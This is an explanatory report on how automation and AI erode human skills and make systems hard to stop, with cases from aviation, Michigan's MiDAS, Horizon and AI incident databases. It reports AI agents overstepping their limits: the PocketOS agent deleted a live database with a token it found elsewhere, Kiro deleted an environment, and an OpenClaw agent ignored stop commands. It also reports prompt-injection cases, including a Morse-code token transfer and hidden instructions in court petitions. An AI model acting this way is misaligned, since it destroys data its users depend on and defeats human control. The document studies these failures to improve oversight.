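Airlines have relied on automation for much longer than hospitals or software companies have relied on AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded how well the pilots coped.

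Most of the 16 pilots could still fly by hand. Only two said they ever practised with all the flying aids off, yet the group rarely strayed far from course, though some missed their assigned speeds. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what had to happen next.

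Pilots also had difficulty diagnosing faults. The researchers secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify a failed instrument. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter failed, five of the 16 did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five drifted off their altitude. When every airspeed reading failed at once, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose lift, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

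These results match a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. This is a problem for oversight, which consists mostly of the kind of thinking that fades faster. But hand-eye skills can also fade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total experience did.

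Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. They found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. This may be because following what the automation is doing helps preserve the skill, or because people who daydream are worse navigators to begin with.

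### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic because ice had blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand. They pulled the nose up too far and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

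The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the investigators attributed the excessive control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". They said the lack of training made the movements worse.

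The crash fits the other category better than deskilling, though people often cite it as an example of deskilling. Nobody had taught the pilots to handle this emergency at high altitude, so they could not have forgotten how. They were probably not unusually bad at it either, since Casner's experienced pilots had trouble with a similar failure in a simulator, even though they knew researchers were testing them.

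The pilots' lack of skill was also only one of the causes. Better training might have saved the aircraft, but so might new probes. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet reached this aircraft. European regulators knew the problem was serious but had not required the change. AVweb also reports that cooperation between the crew broke down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* (2012) reports that the investigators criticised the regulators' supervision too, saying that Air France was inspected less than smaller airlines. A year earlier, Air France had rejected the investigators' interim findings on training, according to the BBC's *Air France Rio crash*.

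### Which skills are worth keeping?

People have always let some skills go when a tool took over the work, usually without regret. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may use the attention they save to examine the bowel more completely and decide which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the effect of calculators. They think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

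That suggests asking whether anyone must exercise the skill when the system is off or wrong. Most people don't need to do long division by hand, because another calculator is always nearby. They also don't need to remember the exact spelling of a programming command, since a quick search will supply it. But pilots do need to know how to navigate, because they cannot stop and wait if the aircraft's computer fails.

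A skill can be worth keeping even if the AI system never goes offline. Most colonoscopies can wait a day if the AI tool breaks, so outages alone would be a weak reason to keep doctors in practice. But the tool can also miss a growth while it is working normally, and then the patient depends on a doctor who can see what the tool has not marked. A second AI could catch some of these errors, but different models often make the same mistakes.

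The test is harder to apply than it looks, because it depends on foreseeing how a system will fail. It also leaves open who pays. Gan and Gan show with a mathematical model why an organisation might let a necessary skill go even if it understands the risk. Their central condition is

∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

Here m is the chance of missing an error while an automatic checker is working, K is human skill and G is the checker's precision. Skill makes misses less likely, but the condition means skill helps less when the checker is more precise. Each hour of practice then prevents fewer errors, so the organisation pays for less practice. The condition does not hold for every tool, since some make an expert's judgement more valuable.

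In their invented example, improving the checker raises the share of errors caught while it is working from 86.8% to 99.3%. The organisation then stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with the weaker checker. If the checker is down 1% of the time, the organisation with the better one still catches more errors overall, about 98.5% against 86.7%. On these figures, the organisation with the weaker checker would catch more errors overall only if the checker were down more than about 19% of the time.

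A company that can tolerate worse checking during an outage should therefore usually use the better checker, even if its staff lose the skill to take over. A hospital may not be able to do this, because the patients harmed during an outage don't benefit from the better checking in the months before it.

Retraining people after a failure is too slow to solve this. If they lose 10% of a skill each month and new training starts to help only in the fourth month, they must begin with about 1.37 times the skill the job requires (1 / 0.9³) to stay good enough until then.

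### Skill inside and outside one workplace

Skill fades mainly when AI is deeply embedded, meaning that people in a workplace have handed a task over to it almost completely. Clerks at a hospital that uses an AI admissions system for every patient will get out of practice, even if no other hospital in the country uses one. If every hospital uses AI only to suggest beds, and clerks still make the decisions, most clerks will probably stay competent.

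Where the hospital can find help depends on how many other workplaces have adopted the system. Suppose a tenth of its clerks leave each year. While other hospitals still run admissions by hand, it can hire replacements who learned the job at one of them. It can also borrow a few clerks from a neighbouring hospital during an outage, or hire one to run a refresher course. Its staff may be out of practice, but nearly all of them will once have known how to do the work.

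If every hospital has made the same change, the new clerks will never have admitted a patient by hand. After ten years only about 35% of the staff will have done so, and after twenty years about 12%. Neighbouring hospitals will have no experienced clerks to lend, and colleges may have stopped teaching a method that no employer uses. Widespread adoption can therefore extend the loss of practice from one hospital to the whole profession, until hardly anyone has learned the skill.

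## Why is an embedded system hard to stop or reverse?

A hospital may be unable to switch off its admissions system even if its clerks still know how to admit patients by hand, because they also need forms, an accurate list of who is in which bed, and a way to tell the pharmacy where each patient is.

### How a system becomes hard to remove

Organisations tend to cut whatever a new system makes redundant. For example, a hospital that hasn't used its paper forms for a year might stop printing them and lay off the clerks who filled them in. This saves money in the next budget, but the hospital won't have the forms or clerks to fall back on when the system stops, which may be years later and under a different manager.

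The system's output can then become the only record. While the clerks kept a paper bed list, a nurse could compare it with the screen and notice when they disagreed. Without the list, the nurse can still walk to bed 12 and see who is in it, but can't check the information the system sent the laboratory last Tuesday. Staff lose a way to notice errors and the information they would need to carry on by hand.

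Other systems come to depend on the output too. The pharmacy, the kitchen and the billing office may take patients' locations from the admissions system, so switching it off leaves them with old information or none. Mistakes also become harder to undo. If the system passes 300 wrong entries to each of four other systems, staff may have 1,500 entries to correct.

Some systems also have permission to destroy what is needed to recover from a failure. If the admissions system can delete its own backups, one faulty command can remove both the bed list and the copy staff would use to rebuild it. A manager may notice layoffs and new connections as they accumulate, but an excessive permission does no visible harm until something uses it.

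### What a stoppage costs

Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and handles them all with an AI system. Its staff could handle 200 a day by hand. If the system stops for five days, 800 cases a day go unhandled, so 4,000 are waiting when it restarts. With 10% spare capacity, the office can then handle 100 extra cases a day and needs 40 days to clear the backlog.

Days to clear = days stopped × (daily arrivals − daily cases handled by hand) / daily spare capacity

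Each day of stoppage leads to eight days of catching up. The result depends heavily on what the office has kept in reserve:

| Situation | Cases waiting after five days | Days to clear |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 4,000 | 40 |
| Staff can handle 500 cases a day by hand | 2,500 | 25 |
| Nobody can do the work by hand | 5,000 | 50 |
| The system has only 2% spare capacity | 4,000 | 200 |
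| Staff keep handling 200 a day by hand after the restart | 4,000 | 13 |

The backlog lasts 40 days in the original example, but no case has to wait that long. If the office takes the oldest case first, nobody waits more than four days. If it handles each day's new cases first and uses only its spare capacity for the old ones, some people will wait about 40 days.

A manager may leave a faulty system running to avoid a backlog. Suppose the system gets 2% of cases wrong and engineers need five days to repair it. Leaving it on during the repair would produce 100 wrong decisions. Switching it off would avoid them, assuming the staff make no mistakes by hand, but the delays would add up to 90,000 days across all the people affected, or 900 days for each wrong decision avoided. The manager should probably leave the system on if a wrong decision means a misspelt name on a letter, but making 900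 people wait one more day each may be justified to prevent a false accusation of fraud.

### Michigan's fraud findings

For almost two years, the US state of Michigan used software that falsely accused people of fraud. Its unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to decide whether people had claimed benefits dishonestly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* that MiDAS followed fixed rules the agency had supplied and was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

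With MiDAS, a case could go from a mismatch in the records to a seized tax refund without anyone at the agency reading it. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. It found intentional fraud if the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. It also found fraud by some claimants who replied that they had made an honest mistake, because certain multiple-choice answers triggered the finding. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment and then had the government hand over the person's tax refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

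Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In total, it reversed about 44,000, or 70%. The agency had accused 49,910 people, some more than once, and nearly 40,000 of them had findings reversed, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

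The more widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of 22,427 cases were reversed in that review.

A reversed finding did not always mean the person owed nothing. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. Three months earlier, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), it had instead attributed 72% of the reversals up to then to its practice of averaging wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks of the quarter. Averaging spreads the $6,500 over 13 weeks, so the person appears to have earned $500 a week while claiming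 to be out of work. The 72% figure is based on only 6,872 reversals, all in cases with some staff involvement, so it may not apply to the rest.

Reversals were still very common when an investigator had been involved, though much less so than when one hadn't. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't show how much the investigators helped. Staff who decided cases used the same rules as the software, so they could repeat its mistakes. A consulting firm had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions, with an examiner reviewing each one and a manager approving any disagreement. That would have been safer than no review, but agreeing with the software would have been quicker than overruling it.

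### The layoffs before MiDAS

About a year before MiDAS began, the agency cut roughly a third of its staff. CBS News' *Michigan To Cut Staff At Unemployment Offices* reported 432 layoffs, which left about 800 employees, while *Employers* (DeSantis, 2013) put the layoffs at 450. Officials said federal funding had fallen and that technology and online services would streamline the work.

The agency had other reasons to shrink. Caseloads had halved since 2009 as the economy recovered, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012), and many of the workers who left were temporary staff from the recession. The state had signed the contract for MiDAS in August 2011, so managers knew it was coming, but there is little evidence that they cut staff because of it. Still, the agency had fewer people to answer claimants' questions or examine the findings once MiDAS was running.

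The delay also had causes other than MiDAS. According to FOX 17 (2016), the backlog of appeals started growing in June 2013, before the software was in use, and peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

### How long the reversal took

Turning off the automated fraud decisions seems to have been technically easy, but the agency took 22 months to decide to do it. The same federal court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes testimony from Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director ordered the shutdown around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system is not allowed to make fraud findings, and the agency disputed this even though it had already turned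 off the automated decisions.

Some of the staff who dealt with the consequences had no power to stop them. The head of the unit that collected the debts testified that she could not halt collection. When people called her unit to question a finding, her staff told them to hang up and dial customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its phone lines.

The testimony comes from a lawsuit in which the claimants lost their case against the agency's managers. On appeal, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) held that two supervisors, including Geskey, were entitled to judgment because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. That ruling concerned the supervisors' personal liability and does not change what the agency's own review found about how many findings were wrong.

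Even a person who objected in time could wait most of a year for a reversal. Grant Bauserman learned in December 2014 that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency wanted $19,910 from him, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). He protested before the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. It declared its findings void at the end of September and later returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the deadline to protest because the agency had sent its messages to an online account he no longer used.

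Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing the old cases in August 2017, two years after it turned off the automated fraud decisions. In February 2019 the state still owed refunds to about 500 people it had not been able to reach. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. Much of that last delay was legal, because Michigan's Supreme Court first had to decide whether claimants could sue the state for damages.

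Refunds could not undo all the effects of the findings. Carr reports that people lost their homes, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later. The agency could correct its own database, but it could not reverse decisions that banks and landlords had already made.

The agency also kept the rest of the software long after it turned off the fraud decisions. In December 2023 it was still waiting to replace the system, which it called "antiquated" in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). That month it told state auditors that the system's age and the agency's dependence on vendors had made necessary changes harder (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023).

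### Horizon and the missing second record

An employer's weekly payroll could expose a wrong MiDAS finding by showing when someone had really worked. The people who ran local British post offices had no such check. From 1999, they kept their only accounts on the Post Office's Horizon system, which Fujitsu supplied. If Horizon showed £9,000 in a branch that held only £5,000, the manager had no other record to show whether money was missing or the figure was wrong, and the Post Office usually demanded the difference.

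British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. In December 2019 the High Court ruled in Bates v Post Office that faults in the software had created false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in Hamilton v Post Office, in cases where prosecutors had no independent evidence that any money was missing. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The lack of a second record was only part of the problem, because the Post Office had also withheld evidence of faults for years.

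MiDAS and Horizon were conventional programs that applied fixed rules, not modern AI, and engineers could in principle trace any result to the code that produced it. The agency in Michigan could identify wage averaging as a cause of thousands of false findings. A language model that judged each claim separately might leave no single rule to find, which would make a similar review slower. But an organisation can lose its staff, records and ability to undo a decision in much the same way, however the software reaches its results.

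### The PocketOS deletion

The harm in Michigan accumulated over months, but on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's main database in nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us".

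The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing, it found that some login details did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a database's storage unit) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the live database.

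This one action did so much damage partly because the agent's token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, although Crane had created it to manage web addresses. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that the process did not make clear which one to choose. The agent's command would have failed with a token limited to the test copy.

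Railway gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program sent the command directly. If the same delay had applied to programs, Crane could have cancelled the deletion within minutes.

The backups disappeared along with the database. Crane understood from Railway's documentation that they were stored on the same volume as the database, so deleting one deleted both. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that the backups only appeared unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. But PocketOS could not see the disaster backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

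By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers partly rebuild their bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs.

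PocketOS could easily have kept working without its coding agent, but the agent had extensive permissions. The rental firms depended more on PocketOS than PocketOS did on the agent, yet they had no say in what the agent could access.

A person could have done the same damage. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong volume with the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed without mentioning a recovery. Crane's post had drawn far more attention, which may have helped PocketOS, though the two cases may also have differed technically. Railway's disaster backups also have limits. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer who had deleted data inside a database, but not the volume itself, learned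 that this was a "very different" situation.

But the agent probably made the mistake more likely. A person who had to search unrelated files for a token would have had more time to wonder whether they should use it. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. That guess fits the facts, but the agent wrote the confession afterwards because Crane asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

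### The Amazon interruption

Amazon's cloud division had a similar incident in December 2025, but the company disputes that AI was to blame. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour interruption after engineers let it make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools.

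Amazon attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls" and wrote that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about it. It called the claim of a second outage "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December event are largely compatible, since someone gave Kiro too much access and Kiro used it destructively. Kiro normally needed approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than intended, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. Gizmodo reasonably pointed out that a person could have made the same error but in this case didn't. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems,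 which suggests that it considered the earlier checks inadequate.

Excessive permissions contributed to both incidents, but the consequences were very different. Amazon's customers could do without a spending report for 13 hours, whereas the rental firms needed their bookings that morning.

### Agents that respond first to outages

Some engineers now want agents to repair live systems routinely. Companies that run online services usually have engineers on call day and night to handle alerts. The software engineer Boris Tane proposes that agents answer the alerts and fix what they can, calling a person only when they are stuck and handing over the evidence they have gathered. Tane has founded a company based on the idea, though he expects that most teams won't adopt it.

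Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to let AI agents handle outages and thinks the agents will often succeed. He worries about complicated outages in which an agent misunderstands the fault and makes it worse by trying to repair it. Engineers would then join late and have to work out both the original fault and everything the agent had changed, perhaps while it was still making changes. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) similarly warns that one wrong decision can lead to further harmful actions.

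Engineers might also know less about the system by the time an outage begins. Suppose a team of five gets 500 alerts a year and agents resolve 490 of them. Each engineer would deal with about two a year. They would be out of practice, and they would no longer know which parts fail often, which settings the agents had changed or which temporary repairs were still in place. An agent might restart a failing program every night for months, and customers would notice nothing while the underlying fault got worse.

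Good records would help. A complete log of an agent's actions could be more reliable than a tired colleague's memory, and Tane's agents would hand over their evidence when they called for help. But an agent that had misunderstood the fault might gather evidence for the wrong explanation, and an engineer who had not seen the system fail for six months would find it harder to recognise what was missing.

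Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, based partly on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, in which agents acted in ways that people had not expected. Those agents were taking a test, however, not repairing an outage. Agents could also reduce total downtime while making the worst outages longer. If they shortened 100 one-hour outages to ten minutes each, they would save about 83 hours. If they also stretched one five-hour outage to 60 hours, total downtime for the year would still fall by about 28 hours. That would be acceptable for a service whose customers can wait 60 hours, but not for a hospital that can manage without the system for only five.

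## What do incident databases show about the two kinds of failure?

A handful of cases such as MiDAS and PocketOS can show how oversight fails, but not whether breadth or depth causes more failures. Incident databases hold thousands of reports, but none of the three main ones sorts its entries by breadth or depth, and the way each is compiled affects which failures it includes.

### How the three collections work

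The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs it to index harms and near-harms from AI in use, as similar databases do for aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a report, and the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, also looks for incidents himself. Each incident gets a number and one record, which lists the news stories and other documents about it. Incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026.

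Atherton counted 148 new records from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for the three months to January. The largest groups in the newer batch were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Another 19 concerned errors in legal and other formal documents, 18 physical systems such as robotaxis, and 11 agents and cybersecurity.

Atherton warned readers not to treat clusters of records as measures of how often harms occur, because the clusters partly reflect what he researched in those months. For example, reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo led him to work backwards through local coverage, and 15 of the 148 records concern that small country. Fewer than half of the 148 events are dated between May and July.

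The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software collects news articles for the monitor, and AI writes the summaries and labels. On 5 December 2026 it held about 19,660 entries, but many describe no harm. The OECD calls an event an incident if AI led to harm and a hazard if it could plausibly do so. Of 17 entries dated 4 or 5 December, 11 were hazards, including a warning from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. Five of the 17 came from that week's news about AI and encryption, and two of those described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

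The OECD's total can also fall. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 when the newest entry was dated 16 September. A rise or fall over a few months is therefore weak evidence that the number of harms has changed.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller and has a narrower purpose. It lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, took 24 from public documents and received two from companies that wished to stay anonymous. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it discloses more than how its agents behave.

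METR scores how far each agent overstepped its task and how much it did to avoid detection. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that hid its actions successfully would not be on the list, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents. The scores also don't account for how many copies of the agent were running or whether anyone depended on it.

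### Sorting the 11 agent records

The 11 agent records from May to July 2026 are few enough to sort by hand, using the following rule:

- **Breadth:** one fault reached many separate users, organisations or copies of an AI system before the people responsible dealt with it.
- **Depth:** an organisation's critical work depended so heavily on the AI system that staff could not stop it or carry on without it.
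- **Undecidable:** the available facts do not establish either condition.

The sorting relies mostly on Atherton's short summaries, with other sources where they add a relevant fact. Incident 1613 is sorted by its title alone. The sorting illustrates how such a classification would work and doesn't measure how common each kind of failure is.

The clearest case of breadth is *Incident 1510* in the AI Incident Database. Hackers reportedly persuaded Meta's AI support chatbot to change the email addresses on other people's Instagram accounts, which let them take over the accounts. Atherton's summary names four targets, including the Obama White House account, but gives no total. Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it 44 days later, on 31 May. The true number of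 people affected may be smaller. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explained that some of the people Meta counted may have been getting into their own accounts.

*Incident 1587*, which also fits breadth, concerns a report by the security company Koi. The company MeetingTV alleges that Koi's AI-assisted platform wrongly linked its websites to a Chinese hacking operation, and that security vendors and network providers then blocked them. Many security firms use reports like Koi's to decide what to block, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026), so a mistake could spread to firms that never used Koi's AI. According to the AI Incident Database, Koi later removed the reference and said that further checks had found no supporting connection.

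Incident 1604, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, also fits the breadth kind of failure, because hundreds of agents took part and staff treated the early signs as separate problems.

Three of the undecidable records describe attackers who used AI. In *Incident 1534*, Google alleges that a China-based network used its Gemini model to help build phishing websites and sent 2.5 million messages to Android phones in two weeks. In *Incident 1578*, extortionists reportedly used an AI agent to attack a company's database and left its systems unrecoverable. In *Incident 1586*, an intruder apparently used AI to move quickly through an organisation's cloud systems. The harm was widespread in the first case and hard to undo in the second, but there is no sign that the victims relied on the attackers' AI.

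In three more incidents, one agent or pair of agents went wrong once. In *Incident 1542*, an OpenClaw agent started deleting the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. She had asked it to get her approval before acting on her emails, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation. It ignored her commands to stop, so she had to shut it down on the computer where it was running. In *Incident 1556*, someone asked the chatbot Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it to a trading bot, which then transferred tokens worth about $200,000. In *Incident 1471*, an agent at Meta posted wrong technical advice without approval. An employee followed it, and for nearly two hours staff could see sensitive data they weren't authorized to access.

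In *Incident 1497*, oversight seems to have worked. Galileu, an AI tool used throughout Brazil's labour courts, found hidden instructions in a petition and alerted the judge, who reviewed them before deciding what to do.

| Record | Event | Placement | Fact that could change or strengthen the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1471 | Meta agent gave wrong advice | Undecidable | Whether other employees followed similar advice |
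| 1497 | Hidden instructions in a court petition | Undecidable | Whether similar petitions got past Galileu elsewhere |
| 1510 | Instagram takeovers through a chatbot | Breadth | Whether Meta's staff could have handled account recovery themselves |
| 1534 | Phishing websites built with Gemini | Undecidable | When Google first noticed the misuse |
| 1542 | Agent ignored commands to stop | Undecidable | How many other users' agents lost instructions this way |
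| 1556 | Token transfer by Morse code | Undecidable | How many other wallets were open to the same trick |
| 1578 | Ransomware run by an agent | Undecidable | Whether the victim's critical work ran on the AI software the attacker broke into |
| 1586 | AI-assisted cloud intrusion | Undecidable | Whether the victim depended on any AI system |
| 1587 | Websites blocked after a faulty report | Breadth | How many vendors copied the error |
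| 1604 | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Breadth | How many agents each employee was watching |
| 1613 | Claude Mythos Preview posted details of a security exploit during a test | Undecidable | How many copies did so, and for how long |

Three records fit breadth, none fits depth, and eight are undecidable. These counts depend on how breadth and depth are defined. If extensive permissions were enough for depth, Incidents 1542 and 1556 would count as depth, and Incident 1510 would count as both depth and breadth. If breadth required many copies of the AI itself, Incident 1587 would become undecidable, because a single report caused the harm.

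None of the 11 fits depth, perhaps because organisations don't yet depend on agents for much critical work, or because journalists rarely ask whether an organisation could have managed without its agent. Judging by their titles, two incidents from other groups in the same batch may involve failures of depth. In one, facial-verification failures reportedly disrupted access to social grants in South Africa. In the other, Montefiore Hospital allegedly used software to replace nurses who reviewed patients' care. Replacing those nurses could remove the hospital's manual fallback, but this would be a failure of depth only if the software went wrong and nobody could step in.

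### How one fault becomes one record or a thousand

Suppose one fault in a shared model affects a thousand email firms, and in the same year ten hospitals have unrelated failures in their admissions systems. The widespread failure accounts for 99% of the records if editors create one for each affected organisation, but only 9% if they create one for each fault.

Editors of the AI Incident Database list a new case as a "variant" under an earlier record if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. But it isn't always obvious when two cases have the same cause. One record covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's moderation system reportedly banned wrongly. Waymo's cars account for seven of the 18 records on physical systems, including one about a car that drove onto light-rail tracks and another about a car that entered a flooded road. An editor working from news stories usually can't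 tell whether the Waymo incidents came from separate faults or from one general weakness in unusual situations.

Invented legal citations show how a widespread problem can produce many small records. Of the 19 records on formal documents, 11 concern individual court or tribunal cases. Recording these cases separately is defensible because each lawyer or judge failed to check a different document. But the 11 are a tiny fraction of the cases in Charlotin's specialist database, so a general incident database can greatly understate a common problem.

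A single fault can also lead to several official filings. The Instagram takeovers have one record in the AI Incident Database, but Meta also had to notify individual US states. It reported 30 affected residents to Maine and, in its *Incident Notification* (2026), 37 users to Nebraska. Adding up state filings without checking which ones describe the same incident would count the same fault more than once.

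The incident count also depends on which database is used. The OECD has one entry for two lawyers fined over hidden instructions to Galileu in the state of Pará (*Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará*) and another for a lawyer sanctioned in Bahia (*Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System*). Under the AI Incident Database's rule, an editor could reasonably list the Bahia case as a variant of the Pará case and leave the total unchanged.

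Collections can also differ on what harm occurred. According to Atherton's title, the OpenClaw agent "tried to" delete Yue's emails, but according to the AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), it deleted hundreds. Anyone judging how much work recovery took would need to know which is right.

### Failures without a date

Incident records work best for events. When an event's date is unclear, editors can estimate it, as Atherton did by dating the Gemini phishing case to 1 May. But if a hospital's clerks slowly forget how to admit patients on paper, there may be no event to report. The last experienced clerk's retirement would seem routine, and the hospital's weakness would become visible only when the computer system stopped.

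Even then, a reporter would probably write about the outage without mentioning the years of lost practice before it. Similarly, if relying on AI did make doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study miss more growths, this appears only as a lower average detection rate, and nobody can say which patients' growths they would otherwise have found.

These gaps affect the record of both kinds of failure. A hospital that has to turn ambulances away will almost certainly make the news, while a thousand shops that each send one wrong email probably won't. Databases are therefore likely to capture sudden failures of depth fairly well, but to miss the slow erosion behind them and many minor failures of breadth.

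### Counts without a total

People can learn little about risk from a count of incidents unless they also know how much AI was in use. The number of new records rose by 37% between the batch ending in January 2026 and the one ending in July. If editors had searched equally hard both times but AI use had grown by 50%, incidents per unit of use would have fallen by about 9%.

The OECD compares AI incidents with AI news rather than AI use. It reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. That share can fall while harms increase. If incidents rose from 100 out of 1,000 AI events to 150 out of 2,000, their share would drop from 10% to 7.5%.

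Comparing breadth with depth would require knowing how many copies of AI systems are in use and how many organisations depend on AI for critical work. Robotaxis are easier to assess because their operators can report crashes per mile. There is no equivalent measure of how many hospitals could not admit patients without an AI system.

### What a useful record would contain

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that public incident databases contain too little information to explain why an agent failed. They divide possible causes into three groups: the system itself, such as its training or the code around the model; its circumstances, such as a malicious web page or excessive access to tools; and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. Investigators need three kinds of information to tell these causes apart.

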